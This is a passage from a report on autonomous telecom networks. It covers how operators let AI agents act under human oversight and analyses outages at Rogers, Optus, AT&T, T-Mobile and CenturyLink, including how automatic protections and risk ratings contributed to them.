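Another widely repeated figure, that some level 4 operators resolve 95% of trouble tickets (records of faults and complaints) without people, is an estimate of what automation could achieve. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, an excerpt from its 2026 benchmark report, states that "with high enough levels of automation, some CSPs [operators] estimate they can" do so. It doesn't name the operators, explain how they arrived at the estimate, or give a measured result to support it. Fierce Network's article on engineers' jobs then attributed the estimate to operators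 "operating at Level 4 autonomy", a detail missing from TM Forum's sentence.

Even if the 95% figure were accurate, we could infer little from it about how well engineers would handle the remaining tickets. An operator with 10,000 tickets a month would still have 500 for its engineers, probably including most of the unusual ones. These would be the arbitrary collection of leftover tasks that Bainbridge described, and the engineers would no longer have the 9,500 easier cases to practise on.

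Operators' use of AI agents is at an earlier stage than talk of level 4 suggests. Almost a third of TM Forum's respondents had introduced generative AI into network operations, but most were still planning how to use it or AI agents. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, November 2026) described operators as deploying agents to analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, with the longer-term ambition of letting agents act without people.

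### What operators let software do

Deutsche Telekom has one of the best-documented agent systems in production. Its RAN Guardian went live in Germany in November 2025 to prepare the radio network for crowds. One agent searches public sources, including social media, for upcoming events and estimates their size and location. Another assesses whether nearby masts can carry the expected traffic, watches them during the event and recommends changes. A third makes the changes, such as reallocating capacity, and documents the outcome.

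In its first month, the system triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets, according to Geelen in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience with Agentic AI*. Deutsche Telekom reports that during the February 2026 carnival season the system identified about 130 large events served by 611 mobile sites, checked all the sites beforehand, and adjusted the five that reached peak load. It also reports that the time needed to manage a major event fell from hours to around a minute. In the company's launch announcement, Geelen had given a smaller improvement, from roughly an hour to a few minutes. Neither statement includes the number of wrong or reversed actions.

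Ahmed Hafez, who leads Deutsche Telekom's work on AI in networks, said at a 2025 conference that the company's agents can choose only from a finite list of actions considered safe. The agents log each action and its result, and a human team reviews what they do and can stop them at any point. For most actions, however, the company was content to let agents decide, according to TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native*.

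Deutsche Telekom is now extending the approach to the whole network with MINDR, a system meant to trace faults across the radio network, the cables and the core. When the company announced MINDR in early 2026, it had designed and tested the system and planned the first production releases for later that year. In October, *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reported that the company would keep human approval for critical changes. Much depends on which changes count as critical. Restarting one cell is usually routine, but could matter a great deal if the neighbouring cells have already failed. It is also easier to draw up a short list of safe actions for a crowded Christmas market than for a fault that could be anywhere in the network.

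Verizon uses automation on a much larger scale. The US operator automated 70 million configuration changes in a year, executive Anil Guntupalli told Fierce Network. That is about 192,000 a day, far more than engineers could review one by one. The figure covers automation in general, and Guntupalli did not say how many changes involved AI agents. Most of the changes may be small, repetitive ones that scripts and controllers have made for years.

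Verizon is moving from level 3 towards level 4 with human oversight throughout, according to Guntupalli. With so many changes, people have to oversee the network by setting rules, examining exceptions and watching results. Michael Hanson, also of Verizon, told the IBM researchers that people stay involved in decisions "that aren't yet deterministic". Once measurements show that an action consistently produces the right outcome, Verizon moves it to a closed loop with monitoring. Those measurements are good evidence about ordinary conditions, but they may cover few of the rare conditions in which the action would do harm.

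T-Mobile's chief technology officer, John Saw, said the company's live network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a severe winter storm in January 2026 to keep as many customers connected as possible. Engineers most need to know a network's state during such emergencies. Anyone diagnosing a fault that week would have needed to know which antennas had been adjusted.

Telstra is developing intent-based operations with the equipment maker Ericsson. The aim is to replace human-defined workflows with systems that plan, validate and execute changes safely, according to RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson and Telstra put intent and knowledge at the center* (2026). This aim doesn't establish that such a system runs Telstra's live network. Telstra executive Kim Krogh Andersen told the IBM researchers that early successes could distract operators from the consistent data models and governance they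 would need for level 4 at scale.

Other work is experimental. Telefónica Deutschland completed a proof of concept in which agents helped design 5G slices, portions of a network set aside for particular customers, according to Telecompaper's *Telefonica Deutschland joins Blue Planet for concept trial of agentic 5G slicing*. The Indonesian operator Telkomsel reported 12.6% less lost wireless traffic and 6% faster repairs in a regional trial of AI-driven predictive operations. China Mobile says that reaching level 4 in its NOCs cut back-office operations labour by over 30% and repair times by about 30%, but these are its own figures, and they don't measure whether engineers could still make the repairs unaided.

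### Hundreds of agents on one network

Most of these deployments involve a few agents with a narrow job. In Fierce Network's *Autonomous networking has a people problem*, Per Kangru, a vice president at the network-testing company Viavi, argued that building a demonstration with agents is easy. He is more worried about operators running hundreds or thousands of agent loops that share the same equipment and resources. One agent improves a service, a second improves another, a third responds to a customer and a fourth rebalances capacity. Each action may be reasonable given what that agent can measure, but the combined effect may be an unstable network.

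SON functions can already undo one another's changes, but agents could conflict in more ways because they have more actions available and don't follow a fixed procedure. Kangru also doubts an academic proposal to have agents bid against each other for capacity. An emergency service might lose the auction, so that "the optimization worked perfectly but the emergency call failed". Operators could presumably exempt emergency calls from the bidding, but they would have to identify every resource those calls depend on.

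Viavi sells testing, so Kangru has a commercial reason to stress the need for it. Kangru gives no example of a live network that many agents have destabilised, and few operators seem to have enough agents for that to happen yet. But vendors and operators are already working on the problem. *Red Hat and Ericsson tackle conflict in multivendor autonomous networks* (Le Maistre, 2026) includes July 2026 interviews with participants in a TM Forum project on managing conflicts between intents. The project was then in its second phase.

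Operators usually respond by widening autonomy in stages. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet of Orange says agents first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within set boundaries, and eventually coordinate work across the network. The operator has to earn trust and prove the value of each stage before moving on. Verizon's rule for closing loops follows the same logic. When asked in November 2026 how it prevents agents from taking conflicting actions, Telia said it was at the beginning and had started with simple agents (Pearce, 2026, *Telia’s path to building trust in multi-agent telecom networks*).

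Starting small limits the damage from a bad agent and gives engineers time to learn how it behaves. It only partly addresses Kangru's concern about combinations of agents, because operators mostly describe proving one action or one agent at a time. Ten agents form 45 pairs in which one agent could interfere with the other, and 300 agents form 44,850. A 301st agent would add 300 more pairs, even if it had passed every test alone. The operator would have to test it alongside the others and keep watching the older agents after adding it, because their good records come from a network without it.

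Kangru also asked how people would know that things were about to go wrong, and how they would intervene. Deutsche Telekom can stop its agents at any point, which is an effective safeguard while there are few of them. With several hundred, engineers would first have to work out which ones were causing the trouble, or else stop them all and do the agents' work by hand.

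## Automatic decisions that caused or widened outages

The national outages at Rogers in 2022, Optus in 2023 and AT&T in 2024 all began during planned work that people had chosen. The software that contributed followed simple rules, and no AI agent had a documented part. At Rogers, an algorithm rated the risk of planned changes, and the rating determined how closely people had to check them. At Optus and AT&T, the damage came through protective automation, which makes equipment shut down, isolate itself or refuse traffic when a measurement passes a limit.

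### Why Rogers rated a dangerous change Low

In early summer 2022, Rogers was partway through a seven-phase upgrade of its core network. Its mobile, home internet and business customers all depended on this one core. Many large operators use a single core for these services because two would cost more to build and run.

Rogers rated the risk of the first phase High and later ones Medium. Its algorithm lowered the rating when earlier phases had succeeded, and after five phases without trouble it rated the sixth Low. Staff therefore didn't have to test the change in a laboratory, get approval from more senior staff or give it extra scrutiny. Xona Partners, the consultants who reviewed the outage for Canada's telecom regulator, concluded that the rating went against industry norms, which call for laboratory tests before anyone changes this kind of filter on a live network.

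The sixth phase changed how the distribution routers shared the addresses of certain servers. During this phase, staff deleted an old filter to tidy up the routers' configuration files. The filter controlled which internet routes passed from BGP into OSPF, the protocol used inside the network. The routers' standard configuration let internet routes through, so without the filter, these routes passed into OSPF unrestricted.

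Staff deleted the filter from the first router at 4:43 a.m. on 8 July. Within two minutes the core gateways began to fail, and by 4:58 the distribution routers had sent every core router more routes than its memory could hold. The core routers had no limit on the number of routes they accepted, and they crashed. More than 12 million customers lost service, including Interac, which handles electronic payments across Canada.

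People planned the upgrade and deleted the filter. The algorithm decided only how much checking the deletion would get, and more checking might not have prevented the outage. The change process already included an audit, which missed the error. A laboratory test would have revealed it only if the test routers had the same standard configuration and received close to a full set of internet routes. A senior reviewer would have needed to know what the filter was blocking to catch the error.

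In the CRTC's *Commission Letter addressed to Ted Woodhead (Rogers Communications Canada Inc.)* (2022), the regulator asked what Rogers's staff had expected the deletion to do and whether the approved procedure included it. The published version of the Xona report answers neither question, and doesn't say whether the staff who carried out phase six knew why its rating had fallen. Rogers redacted many passages, and a company called Vaxination Informatique asked the regulator in August 2024 to disclose them, according to the CRTC's *General Information* page on the case.

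### What a count of successes leaves out

The published report doesn't give the algorithm's formula. The score below is invented, but it falls in the same way.

Suppose a change starts with a score of 75 out of 100, and the software subtracts 10 for each earlier phase that succeeded. A score of 70 or more is High, 30 to 69 is Medium, and anything lower is Low. The first phase scores 75, which is High. The next four score 65, 55, 45 and 35, which are all Medium. After five successes, the sixth phase scores 25, which is Low.

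Five successes are weaker evidence than the two-thirds drop in the score suggests. Suppose engineers initially think the chance of each phase going wrong is either 1% or 10%, with both equally likely, for an average of 5.5%. All five phases will succeed about 95% of the time if the true figure is 1%, and 59% of the time if it is 10%. After five successes, the engineers should therefore favour the lower figure by only about 62 to 38, and their average estimate should fall to 4.4%, a drop of a fifth.

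This calculation also assumes that the phases are alike. Suppose each of the first five adds an address to a router, and a mistake would cut off 10,000 customers for an hour. The sixth deletes a filter, and a mistake would cut off 12 million for a day. Even if every phase has the same 1% chance of going wrong, the expected loss is 100 customer-hours for each of the first five and 2.88 million for the sixth. The earlier phases never tested what happens without the filter, so their success is no evidence that deleting it is safe.

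Operators still have good reason to judge changes by past successes. An operator that makes thousands of changes a night can't test them all in a laboratory, and if engineers have already installed the same filter on 399 similar routers, the 400th is probably safe. The risk arises when operators trust one kind of change because a different kind succeeded. Verizon's rule for closing loops carries the same risk.

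### Fourteen hours to find a deleted filter

At 5:30 a.m., 47 minutes after the deletion, Rogers's incident manager opened a conference call. Most staff relied on Rogers for phone and internet service, so the outage had cut off many of the people the company needed. At 6:00 the chief technology officer told counterparts at Bell and Telus about the outage and warned them of possible cyberattacks. Staff reached the NOC about two hours after the outage began. Nearly five hours into the outage, Rogers was sending SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites so people there could talk to the rest of the team.

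Engineers who reached the NOC still could not see the state of the network, because the management network ran over the core that had failed and the NOC had no backup connection from another company. Rogers had to send people to the affected routers, and the team at first worked without the routers' error logs.

The incident team had only the change tickets left to work from. Rogers had made several changes that night, and the team suspected two of them. It concentrated first on rolling back one of the two (the published report conceals which) and on examining the core routers. The core routers were a reasonable place to start because they had crashed, but they were only receiving the flood. The distribution routers, whose filter had been deleted, were still sending it.

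The Low rating may also have slowed the search, because a team choosing between two tickets has some reason to begin with the one its own system rated riskier. Xona Partners don't report that anyone at Rogers reasoned this way. They do report that the vendors took no active part in the early stages, although the vendors' routing experts would have been valuable in troubleshooting.

Engineers identified the distribution routers as the source about 14 hours after the Rogers outage began. About four hours later, at 10:48 that night, the company's chief executive wrote in a blog post that Rogers was still working to identify the root cause.

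Once the engineers knew the cause, they restored the network, starting with the central and eastern regions. They throttled registrations, a lesson from Rogers' April 2021 outage, and avoided a registration storm. Most services were back by 7:00 the next morning. After the 2021 outage, Rogers had also strengthened its mobile network and improved how it handled changes, but had not fully extended those improvements to the core that failed in 2022.

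The 14 hours are an unreliable measure of how well Rogers's engineers understood their network, because for part of that time they had no logs, no remote access and poor contact with one another. The published timeline doesn't show when they first obtained the logs, so an outsider can't separate the time they spent getting information from the time spent interpreting it.

### What Rogers changed afterwards

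Rogers replaced the risk algorithm with one that works in two steps, which the published report redacts. According to Xona Partners, the new algorithm would have classed the filter deletion as "restricted" and rated it High, which would have led to stricter audits and a requirement for senior approval. In the invented score, this would be like setting a minimum of 70 for any change to a route filter, however many earlier phases had gone well. Xona Partners considered the new algorithm more comprehensive but also complex, and thought Rogers would need experience with it to know whether it worked.

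The new index also assigns a lower risk level to changes that staff have tested in a laboratory. This makes sense if the laboratory resembles the live network. Otherwise, the test lowers the score without lowering the risk, and engineers who read the score may be overconfident.

Other reforms dealt with the crash and the slow diagnosis. Rogers put overload limits on its distribution and core routers. It built a separate management network, connected the NOC through other companies and gave everyone on its incident teams SIM cards from other operators. It also arranged for its vendors' engineers to work alongside its own. A larger, C$261 million project was to give the wireless network its own core, so that one fault would be less likely to take down mobile and home services together. The CRTC accepted in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that Rogers had addressed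 the cause of the outage, and noted the company's confirmation that it had implemented all the measures.

Rogers also automated part of its change process. Software now turns written work procedures into change tickets, which should prevent copying errors. Xona Partners supported this but advised Rogers to keep auditing the tools in case faulty automation or poor data caused another outage. The firm raised similar questions about AI in network automation, including how operators build their models and whether the data and knowledge behind them are sound.

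Those questions matter especially for risk ratings. An operator's archive of change tickets probably contains very many successes and very few disasters. A model trained on it could lower its risk ratings for the same reasons Rogers's old algorithm did, and engineers would have a harder time seeing why than if the software had subtracted 10 points.

### Ninety Optus routers with the same default

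The Australian operator Optus receives some of its internet routes through the exchange of its Singaporean owner, Singtel. On 8 November 2023, Singtel was upgrading software at one of the exchange's North American sites. The router that usually sent Optus these routes was unavailable, so they arrived through another router with a different configuration. Far more routing information than usual then spread through the Optus network.

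About 90 routers at the edge of the Optus core had a preset limit on how much routing information they would accept. Each exceeded the limit and automatically disconnected itself from the core. At 4:05 a.m., Optus lost its mobile, internet and landline services across the country. The outage affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers, according to *The Optus network outage*, a chapter of an Australian Senate inquiry's report.

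Singtel's staff chose to carry out the upgrade, but software on each Optus router disconnected the router automatically. The limit was a default setting from the manufacturer, Cisco. Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, then the chief executive of Optus, told senators it was a failsafe "that our team was not aware of". In evidence included in the Parliament of Australia's *Risk and resiliency*, she added that none of the company's reviews had identified the risk of all 90 routers shutting themselves down together. Cisco responded that its routers had "performed as configured".

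Both statements can be true. An operator that leaves a default unchanged has accepted the manufacturer's decision, even if nobody noticed there was a decision to make. iTnews' *Outage blamed on edge router default settings* pointed out that Optus did not explain why it had used the defaults or how long they had been in place. Bayer Rosmarin's evidence is unusually direct about what engineers did not know, but she was an executive speaking for a whole team. Some Optus engineers may have known that routers have such limits but not expected every router to reach its limit at once.

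About 150 engineers and technicians worked on the outage, with support from another 250 staff and five vendors. For roughly six hours they pursued six explanations in parallel. They suspected their own overnight work and rolled it back, with no effect. They also considered a cyberattack that floods a network with traffic, a fault in the user authentication system, and problems at other suppliers. The useful clue came from alerts in the equipment logs, which showed that the number of routes had exceeded a threshold. At 10:21 a.m. the engineers found that resetting the routing connections restored services.

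The engineers could now predict what an intervention would do, but they couldn't yet explain the failure. They rebooted around 100 devices at 14 sites by hand and brought traffic back slowly to avoid a surge. They turned to the root cause only after restoring most of the network, at about 4:00 p.m., according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*. In its first detailed explanation, five days later, Optus emphasised the routing changes from the international network. Singtel then disputed that its upgrade was the root cause, and Optus identified its own routers' settings as the cause.

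Knowing about the limit might have shortened the six hours. An engineer who knew that every edge router would disconnect itself above a certain number of routes could have checked the route count early. But the engineer would still have had to think of the limit during a national outage, with several other plausible explanations and thousands of possible alarms to consider.

The default also made Optus's backups ineffective. The company had spare routes and equipment, and it had rehearsed losing the entire state of Western Australia, but not the whole country, as iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8* reported. Lambo Kanagaratnam, who ran the company's networks, admitted to senators that Optus had no plan for an outage of that scale, Kaye reported for Reuters.

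Backups protect a network when failures are independent. If each router independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day, the chance that three particular routers all fail that day is one in a billion. But if all 90 routers have the same default limit and receive the same routes, the chance of losing all of them is the chance that the routes exceed that limit, so adding a 91st router with the same default would not have helped.

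### AT&T's protect mode

At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee added a new piece of equipment to the live network to expand its capacity. A colleague had configured it incorrectly, and nobody had done the peer review that company procedures required. Downstream equipment lacked a control that would have contained the error, so the error spread. At 2:45 the network entered "protect mode" and disconnected every phone.

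The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) describes an outage in which more than 125 million devices lost service and over 25,000 calls to 911 failed. People had misconfigured one piece of equipment, skipped the review and loaded the change, and an automatic software response then turned that fault into a national outage. The response was meant to keep the error from spreading to other systems, and the FCC doesn't estimate how much damage it prevented.

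AT&T had configured protect mode itself, so unlike Optus, it knew the rule existed. The FCC's findings don't establish whether the engineers on duty recognised protect mode when it began. They took close to two hours to roll back the change. By 5:00 a.m. they had restored the equipment for FirstNet, the network AT&T runs for police, firefighters and other emergency workers.

The phones then tried to reconnect, causing a registration storm that far exceeded what AT&T's systems could handle. Engineers blocked access to congested systems and rebooted some of them. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 p.m., but some calls kept failing for several more hours.

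The storm lasted so long because so many phones had to register again. If AT&T's systems could register 12.5 million phones an hour (an invented figure), 125 million phones would need ten hours even in an orderly queue. In practice, phones that fail to register keep trying, which adds to the load. The FCC criticised AT&T for setting up its network to enter protect mode without preparing for the surge of registrations that would follow. Rogers had faced a similar problem in 2022 and throttled registrations from the start.

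The three outages took very different amounts of time to diagnose and repair.

| | Rogers, 2022 | Optus, 2023 | AT&T, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of outage to cause or working fix | About 14 hours to find the cause | About 6 hours to find a fix | About 2 hours to roll back the change |
| Start of outage to general recovery | About 26 hours | About 12 hours | At least 12 hours |

The companies faced different problems, so these times are a poor measure of which had the best engineers. AT&T's outage began three minutes after a change, which made that change an obvious possible cause. At Optus, the trigger came from another company's network, so Optus's own change tickets could only mislead its engineers. Rogers suspected two changes but could not reach the equipment to find out which was responsible. AT&T also spent most of its outage on recovery, after engineers had removed the fault.

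AT&T's laboratory tests had failed to catch the misconfiguration. The FCC concluded that the tests either didn't reproduce the live network well enough or didn't check how this kind of error would affect it. A High rating at Rogers would have led to a laboratory test too, but AT&T's experience gives reason to doubt that a test alone would have been enough.

Within 48 hours, AT&T searched its network for other equipment that lacked the same control and added it. The company also changed its procedures so that maintenance cannot go ahead until someone confirms that the work has been peer reviewed. This rule is cruder than a risk score, but it does not become less strict after a run of successful changes.

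### Why networks still need automatic limits

Rogers's core failed within 15 minutes of the deletion, and AT&T's network disconnected its customers in three minutes. No team can diagnose a fault, agree on a response and carry it out that quickly, so some protective decisions have to be automatic, and engineers can only choose the rules for them in advance.

The Rogers outage is the best argument for such rules. Xona Partners concluded that an overload limit on the core routers could have prevented the whole failure. But a limit on routing information also disconnected the Optus routers. The effect of a limit depends largely on what a router does when it reaches the limit and on how many routers reach it together. If Rogers's core routers had cut off the first distribution router that sent too many routes, customers behind that router might have lost service while the rest of the country kept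 it. At Optus, the routers all disconnected themselves at the same time.

Self-isolation may still be better than a crash. A router that has disconnected itself is still running and may keep logs and settings that it could lose if it ran out of memory. Optus recovered in less than half the time Rogers took, which fits this view, but the networks and faults differed too much for the comparison to prove it.

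A gentler rule would have the router refuse the extra routes, raise an alarm and keep working. The network would stay up, but customers might be unable to reach some parts of the internet, and engineers who missed the alarm could spend hours on complaints that seemed unrelated. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways favours disconnecting, but few operators would choose an obvious national outage over an obscure partial one. The gentler rule therefore seems better for a whole network, as long as its alarm is hard to miss.

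After the outages, all three operators added protection closer to where a fault might start. Rogers put limits on its distribution routers as well as its core. Optus reconfigured its gateway routers to stop large routing changes from spreading inwards. AT&T added controls to the equipment that had passed the error on, and the FCC found that those controls would have prevented the outage. Limits at the edge can let software drop one connection instead of disconnecting everyone, which may be its only option deep inside the network.

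Equipment that shuts itself down can also help people reach emergency services. If a phone can't find its own operator's signal, it can usually make an emergency call through a competitor's mast. But it may not look for another network while its own operator's masts are transmitting, even if the core behind them has failed. During the Rogers outage, the masts stayed on, and many customers' phones never switched to Bell or Telus to call 911. AT&T customers had a similar problem if their phones stayed attached to an AT&T mast.

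When the core failed, Optus's 4G and 5G masts automatically stopped transmitting, as designed, so that phones would look for another network. But some of its 3G equipment stayed on, and phones remained connected to it even though it could not carry their calls. The Australian regulator, ACMA, found that 2,145 people had been unable to reach the emergency number, and that Optus had failed to make 369 of the required welfare checks on people who had tried. Optus paid more than A$12 million in penalties, according to ACMA's *Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024). In November 2023, Bayer Rosmarin had told senators that it was too early to know why the calls had failed. Optus did not give the 3G explanation until 22 January 2024, 75 days after the outage.

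## How engineers misread faults and lost access to equipment

Engineers often look for a fault by asking what went wrong just before the alarms began. This works if the fault is still present. But routers steer traffic around failed links, phones retry failed connections, and some links recover on their own, so the original fault can be over while the problems it caused continue. An engineer who traces the alarms back to the first failure may then switch off equipment that is working properly.

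T-Mobile's engineers misread faults and lost access to equipment during an outage on 15 June 2020 that lasted just over 12 hours. The FCC's *June 15, 2020 T-Mobile Network Outage Report* (2020) describes in unusual detail what they believed and where they went wrong.

### Why traffic went to the wrong router

T-Mobile was partway through adding two routers in the southeastern US, the first to carry traffic and the second to take over if another router or link failed. Engineers can arrange this in OSPF, a routing protocol, by giving every link a weight. Routers send traffic along the path with the lowest total weight, so a high weight keeps a link in reserve.

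While setting up the standby router, T-Mobile put the wrong weights on the links of a different router. That router was already in service but could not handle call signalling, the messages that set up calls. T-Mobile had no check to block the mistake or warn anyone about it.

The FCC doesn't give the real weights, but invented ones show the problem. Suppose traffic from Atlanta can reach the core in three ways.

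| Path from Atlanta to the core | Intended weight | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Usual fibre link | 10 | 10 |
| Backup router that can handle call signalling | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Router that can't handle call signalling | 50 + 50 = 100 | 15 + 15 = 30 |

Traffic uses the fibre link while it works, because its total of 10 is the lowest in both columns, so an engineer watching the traffic would see no sign of the mistake. If the link fails, the intended weights would send traffic through the backup router, since 40 is less than 100, but the actual weights send it to the router that can't handle it, since 30 is less than 40. OSPF can't correct this choice, because a weight contains no information about what kinds of traffic a router can pass.

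### The link that recovered by itself

The fibre link failed at 12:33 p.m. Eastern time. Traffic moved to the wrong router, which dropped it, and 4G customers in the Atlanta area lost calls, texts and data. Twelve minutes later the link came back without any repair, and traffic returned to its usual path.

Calls did not recover with it. Phones register for 4G and Wi-Fi calls with the IP Multimedia Subsystem, which at T-Mobile records the registration node, or server, that each phone last used. If that node is busy, the system should try another, but a software error that had gone unnoticed for months prevented this when a whole market was cut off. As phones in Atlanta tried to register over Wi-Fi, the system kept sending each one to its old node, which was unreachable. Their repeated attempts became a registration storm. Once the link returned, the same phones tried again over 4G and made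 the congestion worse.

The engineers knew that a link had failed at the start of the outage and that they had recently added a router. They suspected one of the two, and shut down the link to move traffic away from it. In the example, this removes the path with a weight of 10 and leaves a choice between the paths with weights of 30 and 40. Traffic went to the wrong router again, Atlanta lost its 4G service a second time, and its phones started another registration storm.

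The engineers recognised their mistake almost immediately, according to the FCC, but couldn't restore the link remotely because the tools for doing so relied on the paths they had just closed. It took an hour to reach the equipment and turn the link back on by hand.

Elsewhere in its report, the FCC says T-Mobile kept blaming the link or the new router until 3:22 p.m. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the engineers saw at once that closing the link had made things worse, but still had no better explanation for the original problem.

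One clue pointed away from the link. After 12:45, customers who couldn't register for calls could still use mobile data, which doesn't need that registration. Calls and data travel from a mast over the same kind of connection, so a bad link should have disrupted both, as it had in the first 12 minutes. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the FCC doesn't discuss whether anyone at T-Mobile considered it. Unclear error messages may also have contributed to the misdiagnosis. T-Mobile later made some of them more specific to help future troubleshooting.

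### From Atlanta to the whole country

When the link came back, Atlanta's phones sent another wave of registration attempts, and the software error was still there. T-Mobile's network had also redirected incoming traffic meant for Atlanta's registration system to other regions. As those regions became congested, overload controls passed the excess to more nodes. By about 3:00 p.m., registrations were failing nationwide.

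Phones that couldn't register fell back to the older 3G and 2G networks after 10 seconds and overloaded those too. Emergency calls didn't need the registration that was failing, but they passed through nodes that also directed calls to the 3G and 2G networks. Those nodes kept resources reserved for failed calls until they had too little left for new ones.

From 3:22 p.m. the engineers concentrated on the congestion, though T-Mobile had not yet diagnosed the software error. They reduced the number of times the system could retry a registration, added registration nodes and switched off the overload controls that had spread the problem. They also restarted or replaced some of the nodes that handled emergency calls, and asked a wholesale carrier to hold back incoming traffic. The network was working normally again at 12:46 a.m.

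The FCC estimates that at least 41% of all calls attempted on T-Mobile's network during the outage failed. At least 23,621 of the failed calls were to 911, about one in six of the emergency calls that reached the network. T-Mobile reported 18% fewer completed calls than on the previous Monday, but that figure leaves out failed attempts. Suppose 100 people each try to make one call. If 82 get through on their second attempt and 18 give up after two, completed calls fall by 18%, but 118 of the 200 attempts have failed.

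T-Mobile could not count most of the failed call attempts, because its network didn't record calls from phones that had failed to register. It estimated that the outage had made an extra 1.5% of calls from other operators' customers fail. The FCC, which had those operators' own figures, put the share that failed at 73%, or more than 250 million calls.

The FCC concluded that T-Mobile also probably didn't understand the outage's effect on 911 calls while it was happening. At 2:41 p.m. the company began telling emergency call centres that "911 calls are still completing" and warned them only that callers' locations might be missing. It sent no correction until it announced that the outage was over.

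### Four bad packets at CenturyLink

A year and a half earlier, engineers at the US operator CenturyLink could no longer monitor much of their equipment before they knew what was wrong with it. CenturyLink's long-haul fibre networks also carried traffic for other phone companies and emergency services. On 27 December 2018, a switching module in Denver produced four malformed management packets, the small messages that network equipment uses to coordinate itself.

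Equipment normally discards such packets, but these four had valid headers and passed the usual check for corrupted data. They were addressed so that each node would send them to every node connected to it, and they had no expiry time, according to the extracts from the FCC's report in *Summary of CenturyLink's December 27, 2018 outage* (2019). A filter that might have caught them rejected only packets of 64 bytes or less, and these were larger.

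The packets spread through a management channel that let nodes reroute traffic quickly after a failure. The manufacturer, Infinera, had switched the channel on by default. CenturyLink knew about it but had never configured or used it, according to BTW Media, a trade site that follows the FCC's report closely. Each node sent the packets to all its neighbours, including the one they had come from. If every node had three neighbours, four packets would become 12, then 36, and after ten rounds more than 236,000.

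The copies used up the nodes' processing power. Instructions meant for a pair of line modules (the cards that send data on to other nodes) reached only one of them, and the nodes could no longer carry customers' traffic. Overloaded nodes also stopped responding to engineers who tried to log in remotely.

CenturyLink's own account, *Final Transport IP and Local Ethernet Network Event Multiple Markets* (2018), describes several mistakes. The trouble began in New Orleans at 3:40 a.m. Eastern time, and engineers first suspected an equipment fault at a single site. Just over four hours later they brought in Infinera's specialists. Together they suspected a device in San Antonio of flooding the network and isolated it.

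Some services improved, which must have made the explanation seem more convincing. But all the affected nodes were repeating the packets, so isolating almost any busy one might have helped a little.

CenturyLink then sent people to Kansas City, New Orleans, Atlanta and Chicago because engineers couldn't troubleshoot those sites remotely. Remote access to Atlanta and Chicago returned only at 4:35 p.m. The faulty card in Denver "was not in an alarm status", so engineers had to find it by recording packets and tracing their source. BTW Media reports that a recording made in Kansas City contained an address that pointed to Denver.

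Engineers removed the module at 9:02 p.m., according to the FCC passages in The Register's *How four rotten packets broke CenturyLink's network for 37 hours* (2019). That was about 17 hours after the first signs of trouble. Removing it brought little improvement because the packets already in the network kept multiplying. The engineers' diagnosis was correct, but for a while it looked like another mistake, and they went back to the logs to confirm that the first packets had come from that module.

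The engineers ended the flood of packets by filtering them and closing the management channel between nodes. They didn't regain a full view of the network until 11:30 the next morning, and some nodes stayed down for another 12 hours. When the FCC published its findings in August 2019, neither CenturyLink nor Infinera knew how the card had produced the packets.

The outage affected as many as 22 million customers in 39 states, and at least 886 emergency calls were not delivered, according to FCC figures in Telecompetitor. The count of failed calls may be far too low, because the Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission found at least 13,000 in Washington state alone (*State regulators fine CenturyLink more than $1.3 million for 911 outage*). The commission blamed a preventable technical error and the design of the network.

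### Three causes of slow diagnosis

In both outages, engineers misunderstood the cause for part of the time, lacked data they needed, and couldn't access some of their equipment.

| Cause | T-Mobile, 2020 | CenturyLink, 2018 | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong explanation | Blamed a link that had recovered | Suspected one site, then a device in San Antonio | Operator comprehension |
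| Missing data | No warning of the wrong weights | No alarm on the faulty card | Design of the monitoring |
| No access | Remote tools needed the closed link | Overloaded nodes didn't respond | Design of the management network |

At T-Mobile, a better-informed engineer with the same screens would probably have done better. Someone who noticed that data was working might have left the link alone, and someone who knew the actual weights would have predicted that closing it would cut off Atlanta again. The engineers could neither explain the failure nor predict the effect of their intervention, which are two of the three parts of comprehension.

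But they may have reasoned well from a mistaken understanding of the network. T-Mobile had designed it to move traffic safely to another path, so an engineer who trusted the design would have expected the shutdown to be harmless. AT&T's incorrect inventory had created a similar risk of misunderstanding in 2017. T-Mobile's engineers also had little chance to learn about the software error, because this was the first time a sizeable market had been cut off since the company installed the software. The FCC argued that a realistic laboratory test could have revealed both problems beforehand.

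T-Mobile's engineers didn't fully understand their network, but they may not have lost any understanding. The FCC didn't examine whether they had once understood the network better, or whether automation had weakened their skills.

CenturyLink's wrong guesses are weaker evidence of poor comprehension. The card that caused the trouble had raised no alarm, and BTW Media reports that processor alarms also failed to warn engineers as the nodes ran out of capacity. The engineers had so little information that San Antonio was a reasonable guess.

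Poor understanding may have done more harm earlier, when CenturyLink left an unused channel switched on. People have to imagine how equipment might fail before they can decide which features to disable and which alarms to install. If they overlook a possible failure, the engineers on duty years later may not have the data they need.

Loss of access is the clearest example of a problem caused by network design. T-Mobile's engineers knew that they needed to turn the link back on, but took an hour to reach it. The FCC considers that this hour did the most severe damage to calling of the whole outage. The FCC had already concluded that the lack of a separate management connection contributed to CenturyLink's outage, and in October 2019 it reminded the industry to provide one. T-Mobile created such a connection for the affected router only after its own outage, which came eight months after the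 reminder. Rogers also lost its management network in its 2022 outage, and took 14 hours to find the fault.

Wrong explanations also last longer when engineers can't reach the equipment, because they may have to send somebody across a city to undo a mistaken change that they could otherwise reverse in a minute. But a wrong explanation accounts for only part of T-Mobile's outage. The engineers blamed the link or the new router for a little over two and a half hours after the link recovered, and then needed more than nine hours to clear the congestion.

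### What is known about Verizon's outage in 2026

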